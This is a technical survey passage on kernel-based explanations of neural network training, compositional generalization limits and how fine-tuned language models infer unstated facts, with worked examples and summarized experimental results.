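### Following the steps that training takes

Real training steps are large enough to depart noticeably from gradient flow. In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) remove this error by treating each step as a straight line between two settings of the parameters. They hold the training gradients at their values from the start of the step, which determine the line's direction, and average the test input's gradient along the line, where it varies. The resulting sum reproduced the outputs of a small classifier to machine precision. On MNIST digits, computing the test gradient only once per step, as earlier versions did, was not accurate enough, so they used 200 points per step.

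Bell and colleagues also derive a true kernel machine, with constant weights, for classifiers trained with cross-entropy. This result depends on counting the softmax function and a logarithm as part of the model rather than the loss. The loss is then minus the output for the correct label, so L′ is always −1. L′ previously measured how badly the network fitted an example at each moment. That information is now in the kernel, so the weights are constant only because the similarities vary instead. Bell and colleagues observe that the kernel now contains nearly all the information the network uses.

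Even an exact sum of this kind is not unique. Bell and colleagues note that another path between the same two parameter settings, such as one that changes the parameters one at a time, would also give the right output. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) keeps the sum exact for a wider range of models by not requiring the similarities to form a single kernel.

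Large networks usually train on a small random batch of data at each step, with optimisers such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. Guo and colleagues extend Domingos's theorem to these methods. Their formulas describe the network's average output over the random choice of batches, with an error proportional to the step size. For Adam, the kernel weights some gradient directions more than others. The proofs assume smooth networks, which excludes the popular ReLU unit because its response has a sharp corner. They also prove that the error left after training concentrates on patterns the kernel cannot capture. This gives a more specific account of failures like the one on shapes, because it depends on the kernel from a particular training run.

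### Replacing the network with a kernel

Calculating gradients for every example at every training step takes a lot of compute. A faster approach is to take the tangent kernel at a single training step and fit new weights to it. This produces a kernel surrogate, a separate model that may not behave like the network.

Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, built surrogates from the tangent kernels of trained networks. They then checked whether each network and its surrogate ranked test inputs in the same order by confidence in the correct answer. Across eight combinations of network and dataset, the rank correlation was between 0.70 and 0.88. A value of 0.70 means that the network and surrogate ranked about 85 percent of pairs of test inputs in the same order. The accuracies of network and surrogate differed by at most 2.2 percentage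 points.

Including all the layers raised the rank correlation. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it rose from 0.63 with final features alone to 0.78 with the tangent kernel. For BERT, judging whether sentences were grammatical, it rose from 0.52 to 0.81. Computing the full kernel for BERT took 1,200 hours on one graphics processor, but compressing the gradients with random projections cut this to 22 minutes and barely reduced the correlation.

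In another test, Engel and colleagues added a yellow square to a tenth of the training images and gave those images a false label, so that the network would assign this label to any image with a square. The surrogate followed the network less closely here, with a correlation of 0.57 on test images with squares. But the similarities alone were enough to trace the behaviour to the altered training images. They flagged a test image if at least three of its five most similar training images had been altered, and this separated test images with squares from clean ones almost perfectly. Final features did not work for this task, since fewer than 2 percent of the images flagged using them had a square.

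Engel and colleagues never found an individual output dominated by a few training images. The bulk of the data determined each output, and they warn that showing people only the top examples can mislead. The contributions are spread out partly because they rescaled the kernel so that every input has a similarity of 1 with itself.

### What fine-tuning starts from

The initial model f₀ is not part of the sum. This matters little for a network that starts from small random weights. Bell and colleagues also set the last layer to zero at the start so that f₀ is the same for every input. But fine-tuning starts from a model that already has general abilities, and f₀ contains all of them.

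Suppose a pretrained model has learned that people in Paris speak French, and somebody fine-tunes it on the sentence "Alice lives in Paris". The sum assigns the whole change in the score for "French" to this sentence. The texts the model learned about Paris from have no terms in the sum, but they affect the answer through the kernel, which determines how much training on where Alice lives changes the score for the language she speaks. To give those texts terms, one would have to extend the sum back through pretraining.

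Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked whether the kernel of the pretrained model is enough to describe fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model that fills in missing words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. On 12 of the tasks, a kernel machine built from the pretrained model's gradients performed comparably to fine-tuning. They then checked whether the kernel stayed roughly constant during fine-tuning, and whether a linear approximation of the model recovered at least half of fine-tuning's improvement. Eight tasks consistently passed both checks.

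The kernel worked best when the task was phrased as a blank to fill in, for example by adding "It was ..." to a film review and comparing the scores for "great" and "terrible". Without such a prompt, it scored up to 16 points below fine-tuning on tasks where the gap was 3 points with one. According to the paper's theory, if the pretrained model can almost solve the task already, the parameters hardly need to move, so the kernel that pretraining has shaped changes little and can be treated as fixed.

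The kernel did worse on SNLI, where the model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With 64 examples per label, it reached 65.5 percent, compared with 77.3 for fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues suspect that their prompt was awkward, and the other results fit that explanation better than a limit on composing information from two sentences. The kernel came within 2.4 points of fine-tuning on RTE, a similar inference task, but fell more than 15 points short on TREC, which involves sorting single questions by type. None of the 14 tasks required the model to join facts from different fine-tuning examples.

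## What a model with fixed similarities can and cannot compose

In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) work out exactly which answers a kernel machine with fixed similarities can and cannot compose.

In this analysis, each input is a combination of components, such as a colour and a shape. A representation is compositionally structured if the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. A red circle is then equally similar to a blue circle and a red square, and less similar to a blue square. This assumption rules out prior knowledge about the components. If the features already placed pink closer to red than to blue, a model could answer questions about pink things from that similarity alone, so its success would be little evidence of composition.

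If compositionally structured inputs pass through an infinitely wide network with random weights, the features it produces have the same structure, and so does the network's tangent kernel. The results therefore apply to very wide networks whose kernel stays fixed throughout training.

Suppose each input has two components, z₁ and z₂, and the model has never seen them together. Every training example shares at most one component with this input. Write k₁ for the similarity of inputs that share one component and k₀ for inputs that share none. We can then sort the terms of the usual sum over training examples by what each example shares with the input:

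f(z₁, z₂) = k₀ × (sum of all α) + (k₁ − k₀) × (sum of α over examples with z₁) + (k₁ − k₀) × (sum of α over examples with z₂)

The first part is the same for every new input, the next depends only on z₁, and the last depends only on z₂. So the model's answer for a new input is a value for z₁ plus a value for z₂, whatever the training labels were. A training example also has a term for its similarity to itself, which lets the model fit any labels it trains on but doesn't affect its answers on new combinations.

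With three or more components, the same sorting gives a value for each component and for each partial combination that occurred in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this "conjunction-wise additivity". It limits how the model generalizes but not what it can memorize.

### Learning to add

In symbolic addition, each input is a pair of symbols with hidden values between −4 and 4, and the target is their sum. Suppose training covers every pair that contains a 0, and the similarity is 1 for identical pairs, 0.4 for pairs with the same symbol in one position, and 0 for all others.

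The new pair (3, 1) shares a symbol with only two training pairs, (3, 0) and (0, 1). Fitting the training data exactly gives these pairs weights of 5 and 1.67. The prediction is 0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 1.67 = 2.67, but the correct answer is 4.

The model stores the rest of the answer in its weights for memorised pairs. It has features for single symbols and also a feature for each exact pair. Gradient descent finds the smallest weights that fit the data, which usually spreads an answer over all the available features. For (3, 0), the model assigns 2 to the symbol 3 and 1 to the pair itself. The total is correct, but the 1 assigned to the pair (3, 0) doesn't help with (3, 1). Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak.

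They prove that every new sum shrinks by the same factor:

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

Here p is the number of values that appear with every value in training, and S is each single component's share of the representation. In the example, S is 0.4 for each of the two positions, which leaves 0.2 for the exact pair. The formula assumes that the hidden values average zero, both overall and among the p values. With p = 1, m is 0.67. If training covers every pair that contains −4, 0 or 4, then p = 3 and m rises to 0.86, so the model predicts 3.43 for (3, 1). If the representation has no features for exact pairs, S is 0.5 and m is 1.

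For this kind of model, neither m nor the error depends on whether the new values lie between those in the training pairs (interpolation) or beyond them (extrapolation).

Symbolic addition is also a composed answer that a sum over examples can explain well. If we delete a training pair from the p = 1 case and refit the model, the prediction for (3, 1) falls by almost exactly that pair's term:

| Deleted | Term in the sum | Fall in the prediction |
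|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 2.00 | 2.04 |
| (0, 1) | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Both | 2.67 | 2.67 |

The terms in the weighted sum add up to the output, come close to predicting the effect of removing a training example, and match the two values that the model adds. They meet or nearly meet all three standards of faithfulness, even though no training example resembles the whole answer.

More training data weakens the agreement between a pair's term and the effect of deleting that pair. With p = 3, the pair (3, 0) has a term of 0.86, but deleting it lowers the prediction by only 0.19, because (3, −4) and (3, 4) still provide a value for 3.

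### Rules that depend on context

Suppose each input is a card with a colour and a shape, plus a cue that determines whether the colour or the shape decides the answer. Six colours fall into two categories, and so do six shapes. Training leaves out every card with a category 2 colour and a category 1 shape, and the test uses only those cards.

An additive model can solve the task by summing two values. The first depends on the cue and the colour together, and equals the answer when the cue selects colour and zero otherwise. The second does the same for the cue and the shape. Training contains every combination of cue and colour and every combination of cue and shape, so the model only has to add the two values.

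However, the cue alone predicts two thirds of the training answers. When the cue selects colour, two thirds of the training cards belong in category 1, and when it selects shape, two thirds belong in category 2. The cards left out for testing all belong in the opposite category. A model that relies on this shortcut and memorises the exceptions will therefore fit the training data but get every test card wrong. In Lippl and Stachenfeld's calculations, each kernel model scored either 100 or 0 percent, depending on how strongly its features represented partial combinations. When training left out fewer cards, the cue predicted only 9 in 16 answers and far more models succeeded.

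Because the kernel model is additive, it cannot solve a small variation on this task in which two cues both select colour and some colours appear in training with only one of them. A person could work out that the cues are interchangeable. The model has no value for the missing combination of cue and colour, and it cannot use the value for the other cue instead.

### Equivalence and order

The question about Alice has the form Lippl and Stachenfeld call transitive equivalence: if A = B and B = C, then A = C. Suppose one group contains Alice, Paris and French, and another contains Greta, Berlin and German. A model learns to judge whether two items belong to the same group. Its training pairs include Alice with Paris and Paris with French, but never a person with a language.

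For new pairs, the output is a value for the first item plus a value for the second. It follows that

f(Alice, French) + f(Greta, German) = f(Alice, German) + f(Greta, French)

because both sides add up the same four values. Correct answers would make both outputs on the left positive and both on the right negative, which is impossible. No choice of weights on the training examples can fix this while the similarities stay as they are.

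A real language model has already learned from other text by the time it is trained on text about Alice. Its features may already connect Paris with French, but in that case the composition happens in the similarities.

Transitive ordering, in which A beats C if A beats B and B beats C, looks almost the same. Yet a fixed kernel can learn it, because a model can give each item a rank and compare two items by subtracting their ranks, which is an additive operation.

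A sum over examples may not explain the result, even when the result is correct. Suppose there are six teams, A to F, and each beats the next. A kernel model with the similarities from the addition example learns these five results, each in both orders. It gives "B beats E" a score of 0.86, which has the correct sign. "B beats C" and "D beats E" contribute 1.38 each, while "A beats B" and "E beats F" contribute −0.95 each. "C beats D" contributes nothing because it shares no team with "B beats E".

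But "C beats D" is the only link between the top three teams and the bottom three. If we delete it and refit the model, the score for B against E falls to 0, and the model cannot rank B and E. The link affected the score through the weights on the other results. So even when a prediction is a sum over training examples, the terms of that sum may not predict the effect of removing an example. In symbolic addition, each fact behind the answer shares a symbol with the question, but a chain can have middle links that share none.

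### Products and nested functions

Equivalence has the same structure as "exclusive or". *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) studies "exclusive or" in a different way. Suppose two inputs are each 1 or −1, the target is their product x₀x₁, and the training data has no examples where both inputs are −1. The function x₀ + x₁ − 1 fits all the training data, but when both inputs are −1 it gives −3 instead of the correct value, 1.

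Abbe and colleagues prove that, as the numbers of inputs and features grow, models with random, fixed features approach the simplest function that fits the data, meaning the one that relies least on products of many inputs. The result requires certain types of unit, and a weaker form holds for ReLU units.

The experiments with 15 inputs suggest that learning features does not automatically remove the problem. Transformers that read the whole input at once, with all their layers trained, learned almost the same low-degree functions as the random-feature models. Ordinary networks with four hidden layers showed a weaker tendency toward low-degree functions. This tendency could also explain why networks often fail on longer versions of a problem. If no training example has more than a few inputs equal to −1, a low-degree function can match a long product on all the training data and then fail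 when more inputs are −1.

Composition can also mean applying one function to the result of another. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (Ganguli and Constantinescu, 2026) analyses a sawtooth curve made by folding a line L times. Each extra fold doubles the number of peaks but requires only one more small layer in a network. The fixed tangent kernel favours smooth functions, and the number of samples it needs grows at least as fast as 4ᴸ. With the best possible method, that number grows only polynomially in L.

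That best method is a theoretical benchmark, and gradient descent also struggles to learn the sawtooth. Ganguli and Constantinescu therefore compared the kernel with trained networks on a task that gradient descent can learn, the product of a few inputs hidden among many. On this task, a standard two-layer network had a test error four to six orders of magnitude lower than the kernel's. On smooth targets, the kernel did as well as the network or better, so the gap depends on the function being learned. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) also finds that hierarchical tasks with long-range correlations require a kernel that adapts to the data.

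Some negative results about kernels depend heavily on how the data are generated. In *Kernel Methods and Multi-layer Perceptrons Learn Linear Models in High Dimensions*, Sahraee-Ardakan, Emami and colleagues (2022) prove that a large class of kernels, including tangent kernels, can do no better than a linear model if the inputs vary in every direction and the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of input features. They present this as a reason to study more realistic data, not as a judgment on kernels in practice.

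### How far trained networks follow the theory

Lippl and Stachenfeld tested their predictions on image versions of addition and context dependence. They combined handwritten digits for convolutional networks, and CIFAR-10 photographs for residual networks and vision transformers. They trained every layer of each network, so the networks did not have to behave like fixed kernels.

A sum of values for components and partial combinations still predicted the networks' outputs on new combinations very well. On the addition task, the outputs were too small by a roughly constant factor, as the formula predicts. More training pairs brought this factor closer to 1, as did moving the two images further apart, which made the convolutional networks' features less specific to exact pairs. The effect of distance was much smaller in vision transformers. On the context dependence task, all three types of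 network beat chance when training left out few combinations, but fell below chance when it left out the whole block.

The theory also missed in several places:

- With p = 4, convolutional networks shrank the sums more when the new values lay outside the range of the training values, a difference that the formula does not allow for.
- Simple fully connected ReLU networks added perfectly when training covered the extreme values −4 and 4, although the formula predicts a leak.
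- The kernel of the convolutional networks changed substantially during training, and its initial value of S did not give the right size for the leak.
- In 1,800 models built to separate the factors of simple drawings, a higher S did not go with a lower error on addition, probably because their features were far from compositionally structured.

So the theory predicts the kind of mistake better than its size. Agreement on these tasks is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because both tasks have additive solutions, and a network that could learn other kinds of composition might still solve them by adding.

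Later work on images found additive structure in the learned features. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that accuracy in basic settings fell by 27 to 95 percent on unseen combinations. More varied training concepts helped. In the models that generalized well, each concept added its own direction to the features, nearly at right angles to the others. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that models meeting the paper's requirements must have such features. In these models, training has to produce the structure that Lippl and Stachenfeld assume from the start.

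Their experiments did not include language models, but Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, extended the theory to orderings with an exception and tested it on Llama 3.2 and Qwen3.5 models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. In their main example, each of nine items beats the next one down, except that item 6 also beats item 4. No ranking can represent this loop. A kernel model therefore combines a ranking with memorised pairs:

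- for a new pair, f = rⱼ − rₖ
- for a training pair, f = m·y + (1 − m)(rⱼ − rₖ)

where r is an item's rank, y is the label, and m, a different quantity from the factor for addition, measures how much the model memorises. The exception distorts the ranks around it. If the features are too specific to exact pairs, or the penalty on large weights is too strong, the model wrongly concludes that item 7 beats item 3, although neither is part of the loop.

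Cheng and Lippl fine-tuned the language models to predict which sports team or poker hand was likely to win. When the ranking had no exception, the models generally ordered unseen pairs correctly. With one exception, they stayed broadly above chance on pairs from the same side of the loop, but results varied on pairs from opposite sides, and some models did worse than chance. When only the last layer was trained, increasing the penalty eventually produced the predicted error on items 3 and 7.

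The theory treats all items alike, so it does not explain why most of the models learned a true ranking of poker hands more easily than a reversed one. It also does not explain the effect of rank in low-rank adaptation, a method that restricts fine-tuning to a small number of directions. The experiment does not test the theory's firmest limit, because ordering is additive apart from the exception.

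Equivalence is the task on which networks with fixed features and networks with learned features differ. Lippl and Stachenfeld found that small ReLU networks generalized on it when they started from very small weights, which forced their features to change. Networks that stayed close to their initial kernel did not generalize. In the successful networks, each hidden unit developed the same weights for equivalent items, so what it learned about one item applied to the others. Convolutional networks succeeded only partly. They failed completely when the two digits lay on top of each other and improved as the distance between the digits increased. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) studies how feature learning affects a task where a network judges whether two inputs are identical, using a single setting to control how much the hidden features change.

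## How learned features let a small model infer an unstated fact

In Lippl and Stachenfeld's experiments, small networks solved transitive equivalence only when training changed their features. Huang and colleagues study a model simple enough that we can see what that change is. In their task, which is almost identical to the question about Alice, the model learns where many people live and what languages some of them speak, then has to infer what the others speak.

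### Real and invented associations

Huang and colleagues first tested five language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on sentences about 100 fictitious people, in five groups of 20. Everyone in a group lived in the same city and spoke its language. For each group, the training sentences included the city of all 20 people but the language of only four. They then tested the model on the languages of the other 16.

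Four more versions of the experiment used invented associations. One version reassigned the languages, so that people in Paris might speak Japanese. The others linked country of birth to programming language, profession to a disliked colour, and sport to a kind of music. For example, a model might learn that people born in Brazil code in Assembly.

For each question, the model ranked ten candidates (the five cities and the five languages, or their equivalents). A rank of 0 means the correct answer came first. Random guessing would give a mean rank of 4.5, and a model that had learned only that the answer is a language would average 2.

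| Model | City and real language | City and wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

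All five models inferred the real languages almost perfectly. On the invented associations, 17 of the 20 scores were below 2, some only slightly. These scores somewhat overstate the models' performance, because Huang and colleagues tried six learning rates for each combination and reported the one with the best test rank.

The models had already learned in pretraining that people in Paris speak French, which makes the real languages easier to infer and the reassigned ones harder. A model that always ranked the real language first and ordered the other four at random would average 2.5 in the second column.

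Huang and colleagues call the invented inferences hallucinations and argue that the same mechanism produces them and the valid ones. The experiment shows that the same training can produce both, from as few as four examples per group, but not that the models process both in the same way internally. "Hallucination" is also a harsh word for some of these answers. If everyone in the training data who was born in Brazil and whose programming language is known uses Assembly, then Assembly is a sensible guess for the next person born there. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* argues that inferring from rules that usually hold is part of what makes language models effective.

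### One matrix or two

The argument for a single mechanism rests mainly on a much smaller model, a transformer with one attention layer. Transformers are the standard architecture for language models, and an attention layer combines information from different words in the input. Here the input is a person, a relation such as "speaks", and an end marker. If the model gives the person and the relation equal, fixed attention, its score for an answer a is

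score(a) = W(a, person) + W(a, relation)

where W is a matrix with one row per answer and one column per person or relation.

In an ordinary transformer, W is the product of two matrices. The value matrix gives each person or relation a list of features v, the output matrix gives each answer a list u, and each entry of W is a dot product u·v. Theoretical papers often merge the two matrices and train the entries of W directly. Both models can represent the same functions if the feature lists are long enough.

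Huang and colleagues trained both versions on 80 people in 20 groups. In each group, the training data gave the city and language of one person but only the cities of the other three. Both versions fitted the training data perfectly. The version with separate matrices also inferred the languages of the other 60 people, even with only four features, while the merged version failed.

The merged model is a kernel machine whose fixed kernel counts the words two inputs share. "Alice speaks" shares "speaks" with the questions about other people's languages, so the model learns that the answer is a language. "Alice speaks" also shares "Alice" with "Alice lives in", but that example doesn't make any language more likely than another. Huang and colleagues prove that a merged model with a symmetric starting point gives every language the same probability throughout training, even if the attention is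 also trained.

The two versions differ because gradient descent favours small parameters, and "small" means something different for each. Once a model gets every training answer right, scaling up its parameters lowers the cross-entropy loss further. In the long run, the parameters approach a direction that satisfies the conditions for minimising parameter size while giving each correct answer a lead of at least 1 over every wrong one.

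In the merged model, parameter size is the Frobenius norm of W, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. An entry that isn't needed to fit any training example adds least to this norm when it is zero.

For the separate matrices, the penalty on W is its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. The singular values are the sizes of these patterns when they are at right angles to one another, and the rank is the number of patterns needed. A nonzero entry can therefore give a smaller penalty than a zero if it completes a pattern that the matrix already contains.

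In this model, the correct unseen answer scores higher than every wrong one by at least √(m₁/m₂) or 1, whichever is smaller. Here m₁ is the number of people per group with both facts known, and m₂ is the number with only the city known. For the 80 people, the guaranteed margin is √(1/3), or about 0.58. One person per group with both facts is enough to make the margin positive, whether or not the association makes sense. The proof assumes that attention is fixed, that some regularity conditions hold, and that training reaches the true minimum.

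### Four facts in a table

The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from Huang and colleagues. It reduces the task to two people and two facts, and drops the relation term. The model trains on the three entries equal to 1 and never sees x:

| | Bob (s) | Alice (s′) |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in Paris (b) | 1 | 1 |
| Speaks French (c) | 1 | x |

The Frobenius norm of this table is √(3 + x²), which is smallest at x = 0. A merged model that starts at zero and never trains on Alice's language would also give x = 0.

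For a two-by-two table, the square of the nuclear norm is the sum of the squared entries plus twice the absolute value of the determinant, here 3 + x² + 2|x − 1|. For x up to 1, the nuclear norm is therefore

√(x² − 2x + 5)

which falls from √5, about 2.24, at x = 0 to 2 at x = 1. Beyond that point, it equals x + 1 and rises again. The minimum is at x = 1, so the smallest nuclear norm implies that Alice speaks French. With x = 1, the whole table is a single pattern, in which Alice's column is a copy of Bob's.

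Suppose each entry is a dot product uᵢ·vⱼ of two feature vectors with many entries. Training minimises the squared error by gradient flow, starting from very small random values. "Bob lives in Paris" pulls u_b and v_s towards each other. "Bob speaks French" does the same for u_c and v_s, and "Alice lives in Paris" does it for u_b and v_s′. Because all four vectors start out tiny, they align before they grow long enough to fit the data. They end up as the same vector, with length 1. The unseen entry for "Alice speaks French", u_c·v_s′, is then also 1, although no training example contained that pair.

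### Credit and deletion

By Domingos's theorem, this prediction can be written as a sum over the three training examples. The tangent kernel between two entries in the same row of the table is the dot product of their v lists, and between two entries in the same column it is the dot product of their u lists. Entries that share neither a row nor a column have no parameters in common, so the kernel between them is zero.

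"Bob lives in Paris" shares neither its row nor its column with "Alice speaks French", so its path-kernel term is zero throughout training. The other two examples each contribute about half of the output, because swapping the rows and columns of the table leaves the three training values unchanged. The initial model contributes almost nothing.

| Training example | Term in the sum | Fall in the prediction if deleted |
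|---|---|---|
| Bob lives in Paris | 0 | about 1 |
| Bob speaks French | about ½ | about 1 |
| Alice lives in Paris | about ½ | about 1 |

If the training data leaves out "Bob speaks French", nothing trains u_c, so u_c and the prediction both stay close to zero. Leaving out "Alice lives in Paris" has the same effect on v_s′ and the prediction.

Without "Bob lives in Paris" in the training data, the model still learns that Bob speaks French, which aligns u_c with v_s, and that Alice lives in Paris, which aligns u_b with v_s′. But nothing aligns one pair with the other. Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so u_c·v_s′ is close to zero. The example needs long lists of features because with only two per list, the prediction could be anywhere between −1 and 1.

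The sum meets the reconstruction standard but fails the removal standard, because the term for "Bob lives in Paris" is zero even though the whole prediction depends on that example. The example affects the answer by changing the similarities used in the other two terms. The middle link in the chain of sports teams also had a term of zero, but it affected the answer through the weights.

Larger tables follow the same rule. *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion* (Bai, Zhao and Zhang, 2024) calls the observed entries connected if a path through shared rows and columns links every pair. "Bob speaks French" and "Alice lives in Paris" are connected only through "Bob lives in Paris". When the observed entries were connected and the starting values small, the trained models consistently found the lowest-rank table that fitted the data. With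 disconnected entries, training split into independent parts and did not find the lowest rank. For instance, a three-by-three table with 1, 3, 3 and 9 in the corners and 5 in the centre has infinitely many rank-1 completions, but the model learned one of rank 2.

Small starting values are essential here. When Bai and colleagues used larger ones on a four-by-four table with one missing entry, they almost always got a table of full rank. The link between connectivity and lowest rank is experimental. Their theorem guarantees the lowest rank only if training reaches the best fit at each rank along the way.

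Minimizing rank and minimizing nuclear norm give the same answer for Alice, but not always. If the training value for "Bob lives in Paris" were 0.5, minimizing nuclear norm would give x = 0.5, while minimizing rank would give x = 2. In general, rank 1 requires x to equal the product of the other two training values divided by Bob's value for Paris.

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, studied the extreme case in which that value is 0. Every norm favours keeping x within some bounded range, and the nuclear norm is smallest at x = 0. They proved that for at least half of random starting points, gradient flow instead pushes the size of x towards infinity as the loss approaches zero, because this brings the table ever closer to rank 1. For regression from small starting values, then, low rank is the better general description.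 (Huang and colleagues' result for the nuclear norm concerns cross-entropy loss, where the parameters keep growing after the model has fitted the data.)

So the example with no credit determines the size of the answer. Lowering Bob's value for Paris from 1 to 0.9 raises the prediction for Alice from 1 to about 1.11, but deleting the example lowers it to about 0. One number can't summarise the example's effect, even in a model with only four lists of features.

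### Representer theorems for matrices

Since this sum fails, we can ask whether the nuclear norm has a better one. Argyriou, Micchelli and Pontil prove in *When is there a representer theorem?* (2008) that the ordinary representer theorem holds for a differentiable penalty only if the penalty depends solely on the Euclidean length of the parameter vector and never decreases as that length grows. For a matrix, this length is the Frobenius norm.

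In the table for Bob and Alice, the ordinary theorem would make the solution a weighted sum of three tables, each with a 1 at one training entry and zeros elsewhere. All three have a zero in the entry for Alice's language, so any weighted sum of them does too. To infer that Alice speaks French, the model has to reach a solution that the theorem doesn't allow.

Argyriou and colleagues also give a modified theorem for the nuclear norm. They treat each column of the matrix as a separate task. A column is a weighted sum of its own task's training inputs under the Frobenius norm, but under the nuclear norm it can be a weighted sum of the inputs for every task, with different weights for each column. The sum for Alice's column can therefore include the input from "Bob speaks French".

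This gives another exact sum for the table. The inputs for "lives in Paris" and "speaks French" are at right angles to each other, so "Bob speaks French" is the only training example that can contribute to the prediction of Alice's language, and it gets all the credit. If we treat the rows as the tasks instead, "Alice lives in Paris" gets all the credit. "Bob lives in Paris" gets zero either way, as it did with the path kernel.

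The modified theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't give a way to find them without solving the problem. When the training inputs already span the whole space, as they do here, any table has the required form. The existence of the weights was enough for Argyriou and colleagues, who wanted to reduce large optimisation problems to the size of the data, but the sum doesn't explain why Alice's column depends on Bob's.

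### From the small model to pretrained models

Some details of the table differ in an actual transformer. With cross-entropy, the possible answers compete, so training on "Bob lives in Paris" also lowers the score for "French" after "Bob lives in". This gives the sentence a nonzero term in the score for Alice's language, but the term comes only from that competition and does not directly credit the sentence with linking the city to the language.

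Real training data also contain more than one example like Bob. Removing any one of them may barely change the answer, even though the group is essential, because the others can make up for the missing example, as the extra pairs do in symbolic addition.

A bigger difference is that a language model can look up Alice's city and then the language of that city. The one-layer model instead makes Alice's features similar to those of someone who speaks French, which Huang and colleagues describe as a shortcut around the usual need for two layers. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, found evidence that larger models perform the two lookups in sequence.

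Researchers fine-tuned OLMo-7B on new facts that formed either the first or the second step of an inference. In the first case, the model learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo and had to infer that people in his city speak Japanese. In the second, it learned that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo and had to name the mayor of the city that contains a certain temple. To find where the model used the new facts, they put the fine-tuned weights of one component at a time into the original model and measured the effect. The important changes for first-step facts were in the early and middle layers, at the person's name, while those for second-step facts were in the late layers, at the end of the question.

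To test this, they repeated the fine-tuning with some layers frozen. The table gives the mean rank of the correct answer for the inferences, where lower is better:

| Frozen layers | New fact is the first step | New fact is the second step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model learned the new facts perfectly in every case except the last row. The same sentence can therefore be stored in different layers, and its location determines which inferences it supports. Training the last eight layers was almost unnecessary for the question about John Doe's language, so representer points, which use only the last layer, are computed from the wrong part of the network.

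Feng and colleagues propose that a model learns the second step when it is trained on a consequence of a fact it has already learned. It can then lower its loss by learning to use the stored fact instead of memorising the consequence separately. If so, the order of the training data should matter. To test this, they invented two relations, "dax" and "wug", and matched each city to an animal, so that if John Doe "dax" Tokyo, he "wug" the tiger.

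A model trained on the facts before their consequences, or on both mixed together, could later draw the same kind of inference about new people. When all the consequences came first, the model learned every training sentence but did much worse on new people. Llama 3-8B, Gemma 2-9B and Qwen 2-7B showed the same effect.

The small table does not predict this. If we train it in stages by gradient flow, running each stage to the end and always putting "Alice lives in Paris" last, x ends at about 0.62 when Bob's city comes before his language and about 0.86 when his language comes first. Putting his language first hurts the language models but slightly helps the table, which suggests that the language models rely on a different mechanism. Even with the consequences first, the language models drew a few correct inferences, and Feng and colleagues do not know how. Similar features for similar people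 could explain these inferences, but the experiment does not test that.

A second experiment separated the two steps more directly. Feng and colleagues trained a model on the facts and then on the consequences. They took the change in weights from the second stage and added it to another model, which had learned different facts about the same people. The mean rank of the consequences that followed from the second model's own facts improved from 9.13 to 1.13. When they instead added the change from training on the consequences alone, as a control, the mean rank was 8.38. Training on the sentences about tigers had therefore produced a general ability to go from city to animal, which worked for combinations of person and city that those sentences did not contain. An explanation of such an answer that is faithful to the mechanism would have to include the sentences' contribution to this ability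 as well as any resemblance they have to the question.

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* tests a case much closer to the table. Pretraining has already taught a model that Paris and Munich are in Europe. The paper assigns each continent an arbitrary animal, then fine-tunes the model to say that the emblem of Paris is a crab, without mentioning continents. It then tests whether the model also gives Munich a crab, the only one of the four entries the model wasn't taught.

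Across 70 relations and 11 models, the success of this inference correlated at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the model, with how linearly readable the original relation was. It correlated at only 0.63 to 0.74 with how well the model recalled the original relation, and at 0.40 to 0.58 after controlling for readability. In the table, training on "Bob lives in Paris" and "Alice lives in Paris" is enough to give Bob and Alice similar features. Such linking sentences may not be enough in a large model, so finding them in the training data would not show that they support the inference.

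The models' mistakes were also related to the pretrained features. For 21.5 percent of errors, the model's wrong answer was among the top three answers of a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the original relation from those features. This figure splits the credit when several explanations fitted an error, and it fell to 8.8 percent when the wrong answers were shuffled. The pretrained model's own top three answers included the wrong answer for 11.5 percent of errors, compared with 7.3 percent after shuffling. These results are correlations, although the main one remained between 0.70 and 0.82 after controlling for recall, the number of answers, the number of training subjects and how often the subjects appear in pretraining text. Showing that the features cause the inference would require making a relation easier or harder to read from them and then repeating the fine-tuning.

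## Influence functions: estimating the effect of removing an example

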